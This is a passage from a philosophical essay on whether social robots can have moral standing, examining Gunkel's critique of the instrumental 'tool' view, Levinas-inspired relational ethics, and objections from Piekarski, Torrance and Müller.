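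An advertisement is weak evidence for this. Breazeal was selling Jibo, and advertisements for cars and breakfast cereal also often present the product as part of the family. Gunkel supports the example with experiments on politeness to computers and on empathy for robots in pain, which he takes to show that people give computers a social standing similar to another person's. But Heyselaar could not reproduce the politeness effect, and in studies that compared the two, people usually reacted less strongly to robots than to humans. A defender of the tool view can also treat companionship as one more purpose a product may serve, and explain Jibo's place in between by what its buyers want from it.

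### The word "machine"

Gunkel's most original argument concerns the word "machine". In *The Symptom of Ethics* (2022), he goes back to Descartes, who held that animals have no reason and run like clockwork. Descartes wrote in 1637 that if a machine had the organs and outward shape of a monkey, nobody could tell that it differed in nature from a real one. Gunkel argues that people who thought of animals as machines could then use them as instruments without asking what they owed the animals.

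Gunkel concludes from this that whenever philosophers draw a line around those who count, they end up treating whatever falls outside it as a machine. In *The Machine Question*, he calls the machine "the very mechanism of the exclusion of the other", a passage Coeckelbergh (2012) quotes in his review of the book. He accuses animal ethicists of doing the same. Regan once complained that G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains no thought about animals, and Gunkel says that almost no book on animal ethics discusses machines.

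The history of how animals came to count morally doesn't support the case for machines as well as Gunkel suggests. Descartes classed dogs with clocks, and people came to reject his view because dogs feel pain. That gives no reason to think better of clocks, which don't. Gunkel told Kellogg that anyone who consistently follows the logic by which slaves, women and animals came to count must arrive at the rights of machines. But in each case reformers argued that the excluded group had something that already mattered in others, and their success doesn't show whether robots have it too. Coeckelbergh finds the argument about exclusion convincing on the whole, but complains that Gunkel seems to accept rather uncritically a story in which machines become more and more intelligent until the moral community lets them in.

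The argument works better as a warning about words. Someone who calls a robot "only a machine" may be describing how it works or saying that it doesn't count. If "machine" just means "something that doesn't count", then machines don't count by definition, but we would still have to show that a particular robot is a machine in that sense.

### What Gunkel leaves standing

Gunkel says in *Mind the gap* that the tool view does not cover every kind of device, but he doesn't claim to have refuted it altogether. He expects people to go on using lawn mowers, corkscrews and telephones as tools, and thinks the tool view handles these well.

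Gunkel is less restrained in the interview with Kellogg, who asked about military drones. He replied that armies have in practice already given drones something like a right to exist, because they keep using them even though drones kill civilians. This is a bad argument, because an army that accepts civilian deaths to keep a weapon in service values the weapon for what it can do, which fits the tool view exactly.

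### The charge, step by step

John Danaher sets out the reasoning that Gunkel attributes to defenders of the tool view on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2017). If technology is always a tool and robots are technology, then robots are tools and neither can nor should have rights. With the moral premise written in, the argument is:

1. Every technology is only a tool.
2. Social robots are technologies.
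3. So social robots are only tools.
4. Nobody owes anything to something that is only a tool.
5. So nobody owes anything to a social robot.

The argument is valid, and unlike the usual statement of the tool view it doesn't try to get an "ought" from an "is". Gunkel's complaint concerns the opening premise. The instrumental theory, he writes, works by assuming that all technologies are tools of human action, whatever their design or sophistication. His complaint amounts to a charge of begging the question, which also has steps:

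1. People disagree about whether some technologies, including social robots, are more than tools.
2. The defender relies on the premise that every technology is only a tool.
3. The defender has no support for this premise, where social robots are concerned, that doesn't already take for granted that they are only tools.
4. So the defender assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

The charge depends almost entirely on the claim about support. The premises of every valid argument together contain its conclusion, so this alone doesn't make an argument beg the question. A chemist who says that copper conducts electricity, and that a wire is copper, can properly conclude that the wire will conduct, because she has evidence about copper that doesn't depend on having tested that wire. The charge succeeds only if defenders of the tool view lack comparable independent support for what they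 say about robots.

Defenders of the tool view might say that hammers, steam turbines and telephones have all turned out to be only tools, so the next technology probably will be too. This is independent evidence, but not very good evidence, because some robots, unlike steam turbines, are built to recognise faces and talk with people, and the dispute is about whether such differences matter.

### Tools by definition

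Some defenders of the tool view offer no evidence because they think none is needed. They say a robot is a tool because all technology is.

The charge succeeds against this reply. Heidegger's instrumental definition makes technology a means to an end, but the argument requires technology to be *only* a means. Kant's principle permits hiring a plumber as a means to a dry kitchen, but forbids treating the plumber merely as a means.

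The defender therefore has to say what "only a tool" means. If it means that people made the thing for their own purposes and use it for them, Jibo is certainly only a tool. But so is a robot whose makers gave it the capacity to suffer, so it's no longer obvious that nobody could owe Jibo anything. If "only a tool" means that the thing has no claim on anyone, then nobody could owe anything to something that was only a tool, but the defender can't assume that Jibo is one, because that is precisely what Gunkel doubts. The argument looks strong because it is easy to switch from one meaning to the other halfway through.

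Gunkel's charge probably applies to fewer philosophers than he implies. He quotes Johnson's statement that computer systems will always be the products of human behaviour as if it were a pure statement of the tool view. But Johnson gives a reason for denying that computers are moral agents: they lack intentions of the kind that come from freedom. That reason can be disputed, but it isn't a definition of technology. The charge applies better to the unexamined habit of thought behind a remark Gunkel likes to quote from the writer J. Storrs Hall, that people have never considered themselves to have moral duties to their machines. Hall's remark may well be true as history, but it doesn't establish whether people were right, or whether they would be right about a different sort of machine.

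### Tools because they cannot feel

Other defenders reach the same conclusion by a route that doesn't mention technology at all:

1. Only a being that can feel something has moral standing.
2. Present social robots can't feel anything.
3. So present social robots have no moral standing.
4. So people may treat them as tools, as far as the robots themselves are concerned.

In this argument, "tool" appears only in the conclusion. The argument would apply equally to a pebble, and it would no longer apply to a robot if engineers somehow enabled it to feel. It could still be wrong, but it doesn't beg the question, as Gunkel more or less concedes. He told Kellogg that, from a traditional standpoint, the view of machines as instruments until they become sentient is a "very solid philosophical argument."

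To answer it, he needs his separate case against the properties approach. He presents an early version in *The Rights of Machines* (2014), a paper about robots that care for patients. Like Coeckelbergh, he argues that philosophers can't agree which property matters and can't be certain who has it. He gives three more reasons for doubting that the capacity to suffer separates animals from machines.

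Gunkel begins with machines that behave as if they were in pain. Simroid, a Japanese robot for training dentists, cries out when a student does something that would hurt a patient. Gunkel asks why, if a cry is our evidence that a mouse is suffering, it isn't also evidence that Simroid is. But Simroid's cry is almost no evidence of pain, because we know its engineers made it cry out so that students would be careful with the drill. A mouse's squeal can be good evidence, because nobody arranged for the mouse to squeal and pain is a much better explanation of why it does.

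Gunkel also cites Daniel Dennett's essay *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*. Dennett concludes that engineers can't build such a computer because nobody has a clear enough idea of what pain is, not because the hardware falls short. This makes the properties approach harder to apply to difficult cases, and a defender who was sure that no machine could ever feel pain should be less sure. But it also makes it harder to argue that Simroid does feel pain, and it doesn't make robots any more like mice.

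His remaining reason is a moral dilemma, which he takes from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. Engineers who tried to prove that machines can have moral standing by building one that suffers might wrong that machine. This is a good reason not to build it, as Bryson would agree, but an odd reason to reject the properties approach, since the machine's pain is what would make building it wrong.

By the time of *Person, Thing, Robot*, Gunkel's case against properties had become a set of three problems, which Shimizu (2025) explains for Japanese readers in *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* (roughly, "Are robots persons, things or something else?"). People must determine what makes something a thing or a person, detect whether a given entity has it, and decide what to do when detection fails. Gunkel points out that somebody has the power to make this decision, and that powerful people have often made it in their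 own favour. This is true and important, and it supports careful procedures and some suspicion, as it does in court, where judges and juries also have power and make mistakes. But it doesn't show that such decisions have no right answer.

So the accusation of begging the question isn't enough on its own. Against someone who points to sentience, the critique depends entirely on the case against basing moral status on properties, and that case is better at making people less confident than at showing that sentience is irrelevant.

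### Whether a working dog is a tool

Suppose Gunkel is right that a social robot is not merely a tool. Does it follow that anyone owes it anything?

A shepherd buys a collie, trains her to gather sheep, and will need another dog when she is too old to work. She is a means to his ends in every sense Heidegger's definition requires. He also owes her food, water, rest, and a vet when she cuts her foot. Most people would say he owes these things to the dog, and not only, as Kant thought, to himself or his neighbours.

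People can use a working collie and still have obligations to it, so a defender of the tool view cannot settle what people owe a robot by showing that they use it.

The sheepdog is just as much of a problem for the opposite inference. She is more than a tool in three separate ways. She works on her own initiative when the shepherd is out of sight, as a self-driving car does without a driver. He is fond of her, as Jibo's buyers may have been fond of Jibo. And things can go well or badly for her. We can test which of these explains his duties by imagining her without each in turn. He still has to feed her if she can no longer work, or if he dislikes her, as some shepherds dislike their dogs. But if she could not be hungry, tired or hurt, it is hard to see what he would owe her.

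The relationship between them does matter. After ten years on the hill, he owes *this* dog a comfortable old age, which he doesn't owe the collie on the next farm. Kant's example of the faithful old dog depends on the same idea. But he also may not kick that collie, though he has no real relationship with it. His history with his own dog seems to add a special duty to the standing she would have had without it.

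A relational ethicist could answer, in line with Coeckelbergh's comparison of pigs and pets, that people owe dogs so much only because people and dogs have lived and worked together. But that history may explain only why people treat dogs better than pigs, not why dogs matter.

Gunkel compares Jibo to the family dog because both seem to fall between "who" and "what". The dog gained that status partly because people recognised that it could suffer, whereas Jibo got it from a sales video. Many other things are more than tools without mattering for their own sake, such as a grave or a dead woman's wedding ring. If Jibo belongs with these, people may have reasons not to smash it, but they would not owe that to Jibo.

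Gunkel is inconsistent about how much he claims. In *Mind the gap* he says that nobody currently regards social robots as moral agents or moral patients, and he claims only that they complicate the usual categories. Three years earlier, in *The Rights of Machines*, he had said that the perspectives he was reviewing together give an affirmative answer on machine rights. The arguments about Jibo and the self-driving car support at most the more modest position.

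### The reviews of *The Machine Question*

Allen was an interested party when he reviewed *The Machine Question*. He and Wallach had written *Moral Machines* (2009), and Gunkel accuses them of raising the question of machines' moral standing only to back away from it. Allen finds the arguments in Gunkel's book "often hard to discern". He says that Gunkel ignores what roboticists have written, including the dispute between Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey over whether battlefield robots could tell soldiers from civilians. In Allen's view, Gunkel writes about an idea of "the machine" that cannot be pinned down.

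Allen also questions Gunkel's claim that it is unrealistic to suppose that something could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. He replies that one can be a good surgeon without ever having had an operation. A company would be a better example, since a surgeon who has never had an operation could still undergo one. People hold companies responsible for what they do, but few think that a company matters for its own sake. Allen is right that Gunkel needs to argue for his claim, because otherwise engineers can design machines to behave well without first deciding whether anyone could wrong them.

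Coeckelbergh's review is friendlier but in some ways more damaging. Torrance had objected to Coeckelbergh's own work that summer, arguing that worrying about certainty over other minds is itself a Cartesian habit, and Coeckelbergh repeats the objection against Gunkel. He also asks which machines Gunkel has in mind, what kind of vulnerability machines have, and what sort of violence anyone could do to them. The book contains no descriptions of people meeting such a machine. Gunkel's later work discusses a specific one, Jibo, but describes a promotional video rather than a meeting with the robot, and the question about violence remains difficult.

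Both reviewers expect readers to complain that the book gives no answers. Gunkel leaves them out deliberately. In *Mind the gap* he quotes the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who says that there are false questions as well as false solutions, and that philosophers should show how the way we see a problem can prevent us from solving it. Gunkel says his essay will have succeeded if it leaves readers with more and better questions. That aim is reasonable and makes the lack of practical advice easier to forgive, but it doesn't answer Allen's complaint about the arguments, because showing that a question is bad requires an argument. Allen does credit Gunkel with connecting the ethics of robots to a much broader ethical discussion than earlier writers on machine ethics did.

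### Persons and things

In *Person, Thing, Robot*, Gunkel accuses both sides of the robot rights debate of begging the question. Critics say that robots are things, and advocates say that some robots are or could be persons, perhaps "electronic persons" in law. He argues that both assume everything must be one or the other. According to Shimizu, he gives three reasons to drop this assumption: it has led people to exclude women, slaves and animals; it has produced a deadlock in the debate about robots; and it rests on a Western distinction, traceable to Roman law, that other traditions don't share. The Cree language, for example, distinguishes the animate from the inanimate without ranking one above the other.

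Smith (2023), in a review of *Person, Thing, Robot*, approves of this challenge to Western categories. Miller (2024), also reviewing the book, thinks it may be the most thorough survey of the literature available, but is disappointed that six chapters develop the problem while the seventh, where Gunkel offers his alternative, reads like a sketch. Miller also notes that the book warns against thinking in pairs but divides everybody into critics and advocates throughout. Miller further objects that Gunkel's claim that people are in the middle of a robot invasion makes the people who build the robots seem to have no will of their own.

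Another difficulty is that someone who thinks standing depends on sentience doesn't have to divide the world into persons and things. The law in many countries still counts a shepherd's collie as his property, but it also forbids him to be cruel to her. People protected her without making her a person, because they had noticed that she could suffer.

Shimizu raises a different worry. In Shimizu's reading, Gunkel describes how moral responses arise but doesn't say that relationships *ought* to settle who has standing. But to say that something has moral standing is to say that people ought to take it into account. Shimizu imagines someone who would rather save a robot she is fond of than a stranger. Gunkel can explain why she feels this way, but if he is only describing how people respond, he can't tell her that she ought to save the stranger.

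## Levinas and the claim that response comes before classification, 2012–2018

If Gunkel only describes how people come to respond to robots, he cannot tell them what they owe a robot. Levinas offers a way around this problem. He thinks meeting another person already involves an obligation, so nobody has to derive one from a description. Gunkel drew on this idea in *The Machine Question* (2012), and in *The other question* and *Robot Rights* (2018) he made it his answer to whether robots can and should have rights. Coeckelbergh also borrowed parts of it, and he and Gunkel applied it to animals.

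### The Other and the face

Levinas came from Lithuania and studied in Freiburg with Husserl and Heidegger in the late 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas* (2006) records that the Nazis captured him in 1940, when he was a French officer, and murdered his family in Lithuania. His book *Totality and Infinity* appeared in 1961.

The book describes a person at home in the world, who eats bread, uses tools and lives in a house. These things are different from her, but the difference doesn't trouble her, because she can use, own or at least understand them, and so fit them into her life. Levinas calls this sphere "the same". Knowledge usually belongs to it, since to know a thing is to bring it under a concept, such as "hammer" or "dog", which gives the knower a hold on it. In *Ethics and the face*, a chapter of the book, he writes that even seeing things is a way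 of exercising power over them.

Another person does not fit into this sphere. Levinas calls such a person the Other, and he calls the way the Other appears the face. In *Totality and Infinity* he explains that the Other, in appearing this way, always goes beyond any idea one has of him. He adds that the face is not a set of qualities that form an image, such as eyes and a nose. A woman may know that the man across the table is a tax inspector from Lyon with a bad knee, but he can still say something this knowledge did not prepare her for, including that she has misunderstood him.

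The face also makes a demand. An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this demand as both a command and a plea, "do not kill me", which need not be put into words. Someone who passes a beggar feels something like it before she considers whether he deserves her money. If she walks on, she has refused him something. Levinas uses the word "ethics" for this experience, in which the presence of the Other calls into question her freedom to do as she likes. He thinks the relation is one-sided, so she is responsible for the beggar whether or not he accepts a similar responsibility for her.

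This is why Levinas puts ethics before ontology, the study of what there is. He complains that most Western philosophers began with an account of what beings are and so fitted the Other into their own concepts. He thinks the demand comes first, and that any account of who is making it comes later and remains open to dispute. He was describing what it is like to meet someone, not offering a theory of which actions are right, and Gunkel needs somewhat more than that description.

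### Hume in reverse

On the properties approach, people find out what an entity is and then work out what they owe it. Hume's complaint was that nothing in the first step delivers the second. In *The other question*, Gunkel tries to avoid the gap by reversing the order:

1. People meet all sorts of others before they know what these others are.
2. They have to respond in some way, and ignoring the other is also a response.
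3. In responding, they already treat the other as someone who matters or as something that doesn't.
4. Only afterwards do they identify its properties, which they then cite to justify the response.

On this view, the question of how to treat a robot (the "ought") comes before the question of what it is (the "is"). People who meet a social robot have to decide how to treat it and cannot wait for a theory of consciousness. In a later essay, Gunkel describes the robot's moral standing as a product of the encounter.

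Some historical evidence supports the last step. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2014), in *Facing Animals*, recall the ecologist Aldo Leopold's remark about Odysseus, who came home from Troy and hanged a dozen slave-girls on one rope. Nobody in his household thought this raised a question of right or wrong, because the girls were property. That status had not come from any careful study of what they were like. People often decide a being's moral status first and look for a characteristic to base it on later, and this is the best evidence for Gunkel's account.

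The second step is less secure, because "respond" has two meanings. If ignoring something counts as a response, then a pedestrian responds to a puddle by walking round it, but this doesn't show that she owes the puddle anything. If responding means answering a demand, an obligation may well follow, but then not everything people meet requires a response. Levinas avoids this difficulty because he describes the face as issuing a command. His account also respects Hume's rule, since a command is already an "ought". Gunkel therefore has to show that meeting a robot involves a command, and the four steps do not show this.

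### Otherness and likeness

A sceptic will say that this is only anthropomorphism, and that the care-home resident talks to Paro because she imagines it has feelings like hers. Gunkel can answer that anthropomorphism is the opposite of what Levinas had in mind, because it makes the other into a copy of oneself. Levinas calls this reducing the Other to the same. In his view, people owe the stranger a response even if they never find anything in common with him.

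Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also object that Singer and Regan keep human beings as the standard for judging other animals. They say both philosophers start from something that matters in human life, such as suffering, and then grant other animals moral standing to the extent that they share it. Singer could reply that he has to start from some property, and that pain matters to a pig whether or not any human being has ever felt it.

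Otherness and likeness are easy to distinguish in theory, but the robots in the experiments won people over largely by resembling them. Nao pleaded in human speech, and the robot hand in the study by Suzuki and colleagues was shaped like a human one. Expressing emotions also mattered a great deal in the survey by Ladak and colleagues. A rack of servers is far stranger than Nao, and hardly anyone feels addressed by it. If a robot's claim on people comes from its otherness, these experiments are poor evidence of it, because they mostly measure the effect of likeness.

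### Whether the Other has to be human

Levinas himself would not have applied his account to robots. The Other in his work is a human being, and in a late interview he was unsure whether a snake could have a face. Derrida complained that Levinas, like Descartes, still treated the animal as a machine that doesn't speak.

The American philosopher Matthew Calarco argued in 2008 that the underlying logic of Levinas's thought sets no such limit. If ethics begins with an encounter that nobody can anticipate, nobody can say beforehand who or what the Other will be. Excluding animals in advance would mean classifying them before meeting them, which is what Levinas objected to. Calarco concludes that "anything might take on a face", and that people are obliged to keep this possibility permanently open. He knows that readers will find this absurd, since it seems to let in insects, dirt and fingernails.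 He embraces the absurdity, and points out that defenders of common sense have called every attempt to widen moral concern absurd.

Gunkel agrees with Calarco's argument but notices that nothing on that list is artificial, though it includes even fingernails. He takes the omission as further evidence that moral philosophers exclude machines even when they have included everything else.

Calarco is right that Levinas can't defend the restriction by appealing to human nature, because that would again put an account of what the Other is before ethics. But removing the restriction does not show that anything new qualifies, only that nobody may rule out snakes or robots without meeting them.

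Levinas also had a reason for having people in mind that does not depend on their species. He holds that the relation with the Other is conversation, and that the Other can contest what I say about him and even my possession of things. In one way a robot like Jibo fits this description better than a dog does, because it could talk. But Jibo was for sale, and probably few buyers felt that it disputed their right to buy it. Robovie did protest about being put in the closet, but few of the children concluded that a person could not own Robovie. Slaves, by contrast, disputed their owners' claims regardless of the law.

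### Derrida's cat

Gunkel had described Coeckelbergh's insistence that relations come first as a Levinasian gesture. In his 2014 paper on machines, Coeckelbergh accepts the connection but departs from Levinas in two ways. He drops the restriction to human beings, but does not claim that people should regard robots as others. He says the question at stake is whether a robot can appear as an other. He also thinks Levinas focuses too much on the pair of "I" and "you" and leaves out the wider conditions, such as language and religion, that Coeckelbergh had set out in *Growing Moral Relations*.

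Coeckelbergh worries that even Gunkel's approach could turn into a discussion of texts about faces. His example comes from *The Animal That Therefore I Am*, where Derrida describes his cat looking at him while he is naked. Derrida insists that she is a real cat and doesn't stand for all the cats on earth, and he wonders whether she responds to him. Donna Haraway, an American scholar who writes about living with dogs, replies in *When Species Meet* (2008) that Derrida then let himself be distracted by his own nakedness and by what other philosophers had written. She is prepared to believe that he knew how to greet this cat and did so politely each morning, but she regrets that none of this got into his philosophy.

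Coeckelbergh would like philosophers to study robots as Haraway studies dogs, through stories of how a particular person gets on with a particular machine. Haraway describes the mutual adjustment of people and animals as a dance, and he asks whether people can in some sense dance with robots. He also wonders whether anyone will say that a woman has "met her robot", as people say of someone who has found the right dog. He suggests that people might also feel shame beside a robot, because its body seems invulnerable compared with theirs.

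Haraway's criticism is persuasive because the cat had her own part in the greeting. Haraway says Derrida "had no idea" what the postures and glances between him and the cat meant, and he could have remedied that by learning more about cats. Someone equally curious about why Paro turns its head would learn most from its programmers.

### How an animal gets or loses a face

*Facing Animals* starts from an inconsistency. People eat pigs, which can feel pain, and treat dogs as members of the family, for reasons that have little to do with biology. A follower of Singer would tell them to change their behaviour. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel put off that judgement and ask how the difference comes about. They ask under what conditions a particular animal can take on a face, rather than whether it *has* one, because the second question would make a face one more property to look for.

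One condition is having a name. Farmers' children are often not allowed to name animals that are going to slaughter, because it is hard to eat an animal with a name. Other words make eating animals easier, as when English speakers call the meat of pigs "pork". Coeckelbergh and Gunkel add that the Nazis replaced the names of concentration-camp prisoners with numbers, and that this helped to make the killing possible. Where an animal lives also matters. A pet lives in the house and shares its owners' lives. On an industrial farm, the buildings, machinery and routines leave even careful workers almost no chance of a personal relation with any one animal.

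This is the most useful part of the argument because it explains how decent people can take part in something they would be ashamed to do to an animal they knew. It draws attention to barns and vocabulary as well as principles.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's other example is less convincing. They cite a news report that India had declared dolphins to be non-human persons. A biologist might explain the declaration by pointing out that dolphins are very intelligent, live in societies and call one another by distinctive whistles. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel prefer to say that dolphins gradually acquired a face as people watched them, named them and interacted with them, and that the declaration itself changed their moral standing. But much of getting to know dolphins was finding out that they were intelligent and social. If people had found out instead that dolphins were clockwork, it is hard to believe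 that anyone would have declared them persons.

### Piekarski's criticism

The philosopher Michał Piekarski published a response in the same journal in 2016. He agreed that philosophers should ask what makes it possible to think of an animal as counting morally, but objected that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel had shifted from this question to an empirical one about which animals people happen to bring close to them. He argued that changing farming practices and vocabulary would not explain why animals fall outside human ethics.

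His own explanation was that human ethics is an ethics for beings who speak. If a duck flew up to a hunter and begged for its life in words, he suggested, people would soon think differently about hunting. Since ducks won't do this, he proposed to base concern for them on a commitment that people make to themselves, to treat animals well because they want to be better people.

In their reply, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel deny that their question is empirical in Piekarski's sense. They are investigating how an animal can come to appear as an other, not what faculties animals have. Technological practices belong in that inquiry because they affect how people think and talk. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel use "language" to mean the power to name others and so bring them closer or push them away, not the ability to speak, which would be another property. They think Piekarski has returned to the approach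 based on properties, which all three of them reject.

They object most strongly to Piekarski's notion of commitment to oneself, which they call, after Levinas, an "ethics of the Same". It starts with me and my character and only then reaches the animal. For Levinas, ethics starts with the other, who interrupts my concern with myself. The objection is a good one, because Piekarski's proposal shares a weakness with Kant's remarks about the old dog. Both place the reason for kindness in the person who is kind.

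Piekarski has the stronger argument on the main point. Explaining how pigs come to appear as raw material does not show that seeing them that way is wrong. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel had themselves said in *Facing Animals* that their analysis takes no straightforward moral position and does not imply that farmers should treat their animals more personally. They cannot easily say this and also claim, with Levinas, that the face obliges people to respond.

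### A cry in the dark

Suppose a hiker hears a cry from a dark field and runs towards it. She doesn't know who is there, and it would be wrong to stand on the path wondering. Then she finds that the noise came from a rusty gate swinging in the wind.

She was right to run before she knew what she was responding to. Levinas and Gunkel are correct about this much, and it would be terrible advice to demand proof of sentience before anyone moved. But she owes the gate nothing. Running was right because somebody might have been hurt, and that reason is gone once she knows that nobody was. The fact that she responded before she found out does not settle which of the two justifies the other.

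The claim that people respond before they have classified anything is also doubtful. Brain recordings by Suzuki and colleagues are weak evidence that people begin to react differently to human and robot hands within the first half-second.

A better reading of Levinas's claim is that people need to justify themselves only because somebody can call them to account. The hiker would never have to explain why she stayed on the path if no one could ask. On this reading, the Other has priority in justification, because giving reasons is already a way of answering someone. Levinas did not mean that the response comes first in time.

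That is a serious argument, and it explains why asking a stranger to prove that he is conscious would be offensive as well as silly. It works best for beings who can ask for reasons or reject the ones they get. Babies and dogs can't, so a follower of Levinas needs some further account of how they make demands. Anyone who wants to include robots needs one too, unless a robot's words count as asking.

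### A face that engineers designed

Horstmann and colleagues wrote the robot Nao's plea not to be switched off. If the plea gave Nao a real moral claim on the people who heard it, then anyone who still tried to switch the robot off did Nao some wrong, and the researchers had created that claim by adding two sentences to a program.

A gardener can put up a sign on a lawn that reads "Please don't walk on me". The sign probably works, but everyone understands that the request comes from the gardener, not the grass. Similarly, someone who hears Nao's plea is arguably hearing from the people who wrote it. The writers may have a claim on the listener, for instance that she should not damage their equipment, but this is different from the claim that the words express.

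Gunkel could reply that human faces are also shaped to draw a response. Babies have large eyes and a cry that adults find very hard to ignore, and evolution presumably favoured both because they bring help. A beggar may also choose his expression to attract help. Babies and beggars still have a claim on other people, so a robot's claim cannot be dismissed merely because someone designed its face.

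The reply is correct, but it shows only that design isn't decisive. A baby cries to get help that she needs. Someone who doubts that the beggar is as miserable as he looks can ask him, or notice that he has no shoes. In both cases people can find out more than the expression shows, and what they find can strengthen or weaken the claim. Anyone who looks behind Nao's plea finds the script. Checking in this way means asking about properties, and a strict follower of Levinas would have to object. But without such a check, a company could place its customers under an obligation by giving its vacuum cleaner a trembling voice.

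Levinas's own definition of a face also counts against the designed face. He said that a face continually overflows whatever image people have of it, and is not a set of qualities that form an image. Designers of social robots choose such a set of qualities, including the size of the eyes and the pitch of the voice, to produce a reaction they have predicted. A robot might still surprise them, as AlphaGo surprised its makers, but a surprising move at Go places no one under an obligation.

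### Openness to everything

Calarco's conclusion implies that people should not laugh at a new claim merely because it is new, and should be ready to find that they have overlooked someone. This is sound advice given how often people have overlooked others, and they could follow it when they meet an unfamiliar animal or machine.

The claim that response comes before classification doesn't help someone choose what to do. If a fingernail might take on a face, so might the nail scissors, and she still has to decide whether to cut. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel admit in *Facing Animals* that leaving the matter undecided may be a practical problem for people who must settle what to eat, though they think it is less of a problem for moral theory. In his later essay, Gunkel goes further and argues that every attempt to include more beings leaves something out. He wants philosophers to face these exclusions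 and question the whole history of ethics because of them. This may keep philosophers honest, but it doesn't help a care-home manager with a small budget decide whether repairing a broken Paro matters more than an outing for the residents.

On Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher says he finds it a little disingenuous to offer no guidance when the reason for asking about moral standing is to avoid mistreating anyone. He also fears that the approach could excuse complacency, because people who don't name the cows in the fields or invite them indoors might conclude that they needn't care about them. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would not draw that conclusion, and their account of industrial farms reads like a criticism of the farms. But that criticism has force only if the animals, which feel the cold whether or not they have names, have a claim on people before anyone names them.

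The same question arises about Bryson's advice that robots should not look human. In the terms of *Facing Animals*, she is asking builders to stop robots from taking on a face, much as a farmer stops his children from naming the pigs. The farmer's rule is troubling because it hides an animal that can suffer. Bryson's advice would be troubling for the same reason if a robot in a plain grey case could suffer, but no one could learn whether it did by encountering the case.

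## Whether relations can ground moral standing: objections and replies, 2014–2026

In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Steve Torrance (2014) gave an early and detailed criticism of the relational approach. He based it on the point that anyone who thinks suffering matters morally will want to know whether a machine can suffer, and meeting the machine may not tell them. Realists, in his account, hold that there are correct answers to whether a creature is conscious and whether it counts morally, even if nobody can ever be sure of them. Social relationists deny this and say that the answers depend on the attitudes and practices a society develops.

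### The robot gardener

Torrance imagines a robot that looks after a household's garden. Whenever it mows or weeds poorly, its owner treats it in ways that make it show convincing signs of distress. A realist thinks that whether this treatment is acceptable depends largely on whether the robot really feels distress, while a relationist thinks that neither question has a correct answer beyond whatever society comes to accept.

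Torrance links the two questions because conscious experience usually feels good or bad to some degree. A humming fan is mildly irritating, and a plunge into a cold sea is both pleasant and unpleasant. Life can therefore go well or badly for a conscious being, and Torrance thinks this is a central concern of ethics. A lawnmower running on the wrong fuel, by contrast, "suffers" only in that it works badly.

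Torrance gives two arguments that consciousness is a matter of fact. First, he compares it with life on distant planets. Astronomers may disagree for decades about what would count as evidence of such life, and their research depends on funding and politics, but whether life exists there depends on none of this. Second, he imagines robots of the distant future holding a conference on whether humans are conscious, at which some delegates argue that there is no fact of the matter. He suspects that very few humans listening would be comfortable with that position, and someone with toothache would certainly think it left something out.

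Torrance also answers the doubts about other minds that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh rely on. If two people are physically alike in every relevant way and one has feelings, it would be inexplicable for the other to have none. This argument works well for people and fairly well for other mammals. It does not help with a robot that behaves like a person but has a completely different physical make-up, and Torrance accepts that such robots are the hardest cases.

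The conference example is the better of Torrance's two arguments, but it establishes realism only about pain, not about morality. Torrance admits in a note that someone could accept the first without the second. A relationist could therefore agree that the gardener either feels distress or doesn't, and still say that only a community can make its distress matter. Torrance connects the two kinds of realism by claiming that ethics is largely about wellbeing. That moral premise is very plausible, but Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have not agreed to it.

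Torrance's most practical objection concerns mistakes about machine sentience. People who wrongly believe that millions of machines are sentient may give them resources that human beings need, while people who wrongly believe that the machines feel nothing may inflict suffering on a vast scale. Torrance does not see how a relationist can count either belief as a mistake. A relationist can say that later generations might see the machines differently, but that is only a change of attitude unless the earlier attitude was wrong about something.

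He does concede that society influences how people understand their own minds, and that relationists deal better than realists with people's tendency to humanise machines. He also proposes eleven tests for machines, ranging from having something like a nervous system or a metabolism to interacting fluently with people and reporting on their own consciousness. Philosophers who tie consciousness to living bodies will weight these tests differently from those who tie it to thinking, so the list won't end the argument. But it gives them something to investigate other than public opinion.

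People already treat simple robots as if they had minds. In 2015 the philosopher Anne Gerdes warned that the relational approach might lead philosophers to forget the "as if" and lose sight of what matters between human beings. She preferred a Kantian account that keeps human beings at the centre. Coeckelbergh has a fairly good answer, because he looks for experiences in which a robot is more than a machine to somebody but less than another person, and someone can have such an experience without mistaking the robot for a friend.

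### Müller's pencils

Müller first tries to work out what Gunkel's argument is. A defender of the properties approach says that robots don't meet the requirements for moral standing and therefore don't have it. Gunkel rejects the requirements. But this doesn't show that robots have moral standing, only that the defender needs a different reason for saying they don't. Relationists must therefore offer a positive reason of their own. Müller finds one in Coeckelbergh's remark that humans construct moral standing, and in Gunkel's that it depends on how people decide to respond to the other. He reconstructs it like this:

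1. If I feel responsible for something, it has moral standing.
2. I feel responsible for robots.
3. So robots have moral standing.

The argument is valid, and its second premise is true of many people. Müller objects by replacing "robots" with "pencils". The argument is still valid, and the second premise is still true, at least of Müller, who is fond of nice pencils and expects himself and others to treat them with care and respect. But the conclusion is now that pencils have moral standing, which he calls pretty close to absurd. He attributes the error to the first premise.

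Müller then tries to improve that premise by supposing that a whole society, not just one person, has to feel responsible. He imagines a society of pencil-worshippers, who could reasonably ask visitors to respect their pencils and customs, but not to believe that a pencil has moral standing. Likewise, he says, nobody would conclude that red-haired women lack moral standing just because some society thinks so.

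Or perhaps the feeling of responsibility has to survive reflection, so that after thinking about it I still want to feel responsible. This would rule out a passing mood, such as the pity of someone who winces when a robot falls over and feels silly a moment later. But Müller can think about his pencils at length and still be happy to care for them, so the requirement would not exclude them.

Neither Gunkel nor Coeckelbergh would accept the first premise as it stands. Gunkel follows Levinas, for whom the response answers a demand rather than starting from a person's liking for something. Coeckelbergh thinks that language and shared practices limit how an individual can see things. Both could say that Müller has the wrong sort of relation with his pencils, since a pencil never seems to ask anything of him. That would exclude the pencils, but it requires a test for the right sort of relation,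 which relationists would then have to defend. If seeming to be in distress is enough to pass, for example, Nao passes when it pleads to be left on.

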